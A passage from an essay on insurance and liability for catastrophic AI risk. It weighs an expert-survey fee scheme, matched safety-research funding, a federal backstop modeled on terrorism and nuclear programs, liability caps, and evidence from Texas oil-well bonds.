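If 30 percent of experts think the risk is above 1 percent, but the group predicted that only 20 percent would, those experts get a positive score of log(1.5). If the two percentages were reversed, their score would be negative. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than the group predicted. This works only if each expert believes that most of the others are being honest too.

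Developers would save money by understating the risk, so Trout proposes ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. The company's answers could still affect its rivals' fees, so it might instead exaggerate the danger of their models. Trout relies on a large majority of independent experts to outvote such answers, and on heavy fines for collusion.

With this method, a developer could reveal what it knew about the danger without giving away trade secrets. But the method rewards answers for being surprisingly common, and no payment depends on whether the disaster happens. If every expert overlooks the same danger, the survey won't detect it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing, and basing billion-dollar fees on it before it has been tested further would be risky.

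The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the usual matching formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get no match. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. This could help pay for research that benefits every developer but that none wants to fund alone, though four companies could agree to support one another's pet projects.

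A flat tax on the industry would be much simpler, but it would do little for safety. Trout's later work cites the federal oil spill fund, which is funded mostly by a fixed charge per barrel, however careful the company is. The fees that nuclear operators once paid the government for indemnity had the same fault, because they depended only on the plant's maximum power.

### When the state pays the rest

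CSIS proposes a federal backstop that would pay for certified AI catastrophes after the industry had covered a set amount of the losses. It thinks Congress should design the backstop now and introduce it in stages. Its models include the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 because insurers had withdrawn from terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks. Trout and colleagues report that, after insurers withdrew, airlines and builders had to stop work because they couldn't meet the insurance terms in their loans.

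Under the terrorism program, an insurer pays its own deductible and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. On the same terms, an AI insurer with a $2 billion policy and a $400 million deductible would pay $720 million of a full claim. That is nearly two-thirds less than it would pay alone, and its reason to monitor the developer would shrink accordingly. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear scheme, which has earned the government a small net income.

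A limit on what the developer owes would be even more harmful. A developer with $131 billion at stake saves an expected $1.31 billion by taking a precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. If the law capped its liability at $20 billion, the same precaution would save it only $200 million. Trout thinks a high enough limit would do little harm, because beyond some point developers probably don't become more careful as their liability grows. That is plausible, but nobody knows where that point is. A backstop could avoid the problem by paying the victims and then recovering whatever it could from the developer.

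The best argument for a formal government backstop is that the state already provides an implicit one for free. No government could credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe, so developers and insurers can count on that help whatever the law says. If the government formalized this promise, it could charge for it and attach conditions, such as better security. It could also tell insurers how models had scored on secret national-security tests, which no private evaluator could run. But politicians might set the price too low, because they don't lose their own money when a claim arrives.

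A cheaper first step would be to estimate how large the losses might be. The Treasury's terrorism program asks insurers what an imaginary attack would cost them, and AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI. The exercise could reveal that many insurers were exposed to the same model, though it wouldn't show how likely a disaster is.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Who monitors the developer | Main effect on incentives |
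|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurer | The insurer and its reinsurers, up to the policy limit | The insurer, if its stake is large enough | Depends on whether premiums reward care |
| Mutual | All members, up to the policy limit | The members and the mutual's staff | Strong peer pressure, but a shared interest in secrecy |
| Shared residual liability | The developer at fault, then its rivals | Rivals, if they can organize | Keeps the developer's own liability whole |
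| Catastrophe bond | Investors, up to the money set aside | Nobody, unless someone else inspects | Price may warn of danger |
| Trout's government scheme | Taxpayers, with fees collected in advance | Experts, through a survey | Rewards care only if the fee falls when risk does |
| Federal backstop | Insurers first, then taxpayers | Insurers, with less at stake | Weakens care unless the state charges for the risk |

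### Does a partial bond still help?

A bond that covers only part of the harm may still be worth having, and Texas offers evidence on this. Oil and gas companies there must plug their wells when production ends, to stop them from leaking. Small companies sometimes went bankrupt instead and left the wells for the state to plug. In the early 2000s Texas began to require nearly all operators to post a bond or other financial security. A company with ten wells or fewer could post $25,000, and one with a hundred or more could post $250,000, far less than it would typically cost to plug them all.

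The economist Judson Boomhower studied the change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). About 6 percent of producers, mostly small companies with poor environmental records, left the market when they had to comply. The small companies that stayed produced less, left fewer wells unplugged and broke fewer water-protection rules. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. The bonds improved safety partly by changing which companies were in the business, even though they didn't cover the full cost.

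This is good evidence for requiring bonds from companies that could otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy. A thinly funded startup that wanted to train a dangerous model would be comparable, and so would a small auditor with little to lose. Plugging a well is also a clear duty that an inspector can check, like appearing in court.

The study's findings apply much less to the largest AI developers. A $25,000 bond put at risk money that a small Texas driller might otherwise never have had to pay. A $1 billion bond against harm would add almost nothing to the incentives of a company with $131 billion, because a court could already take that much from it. A compliance bond, which can be forfeited even if no harm occurs, would add more.
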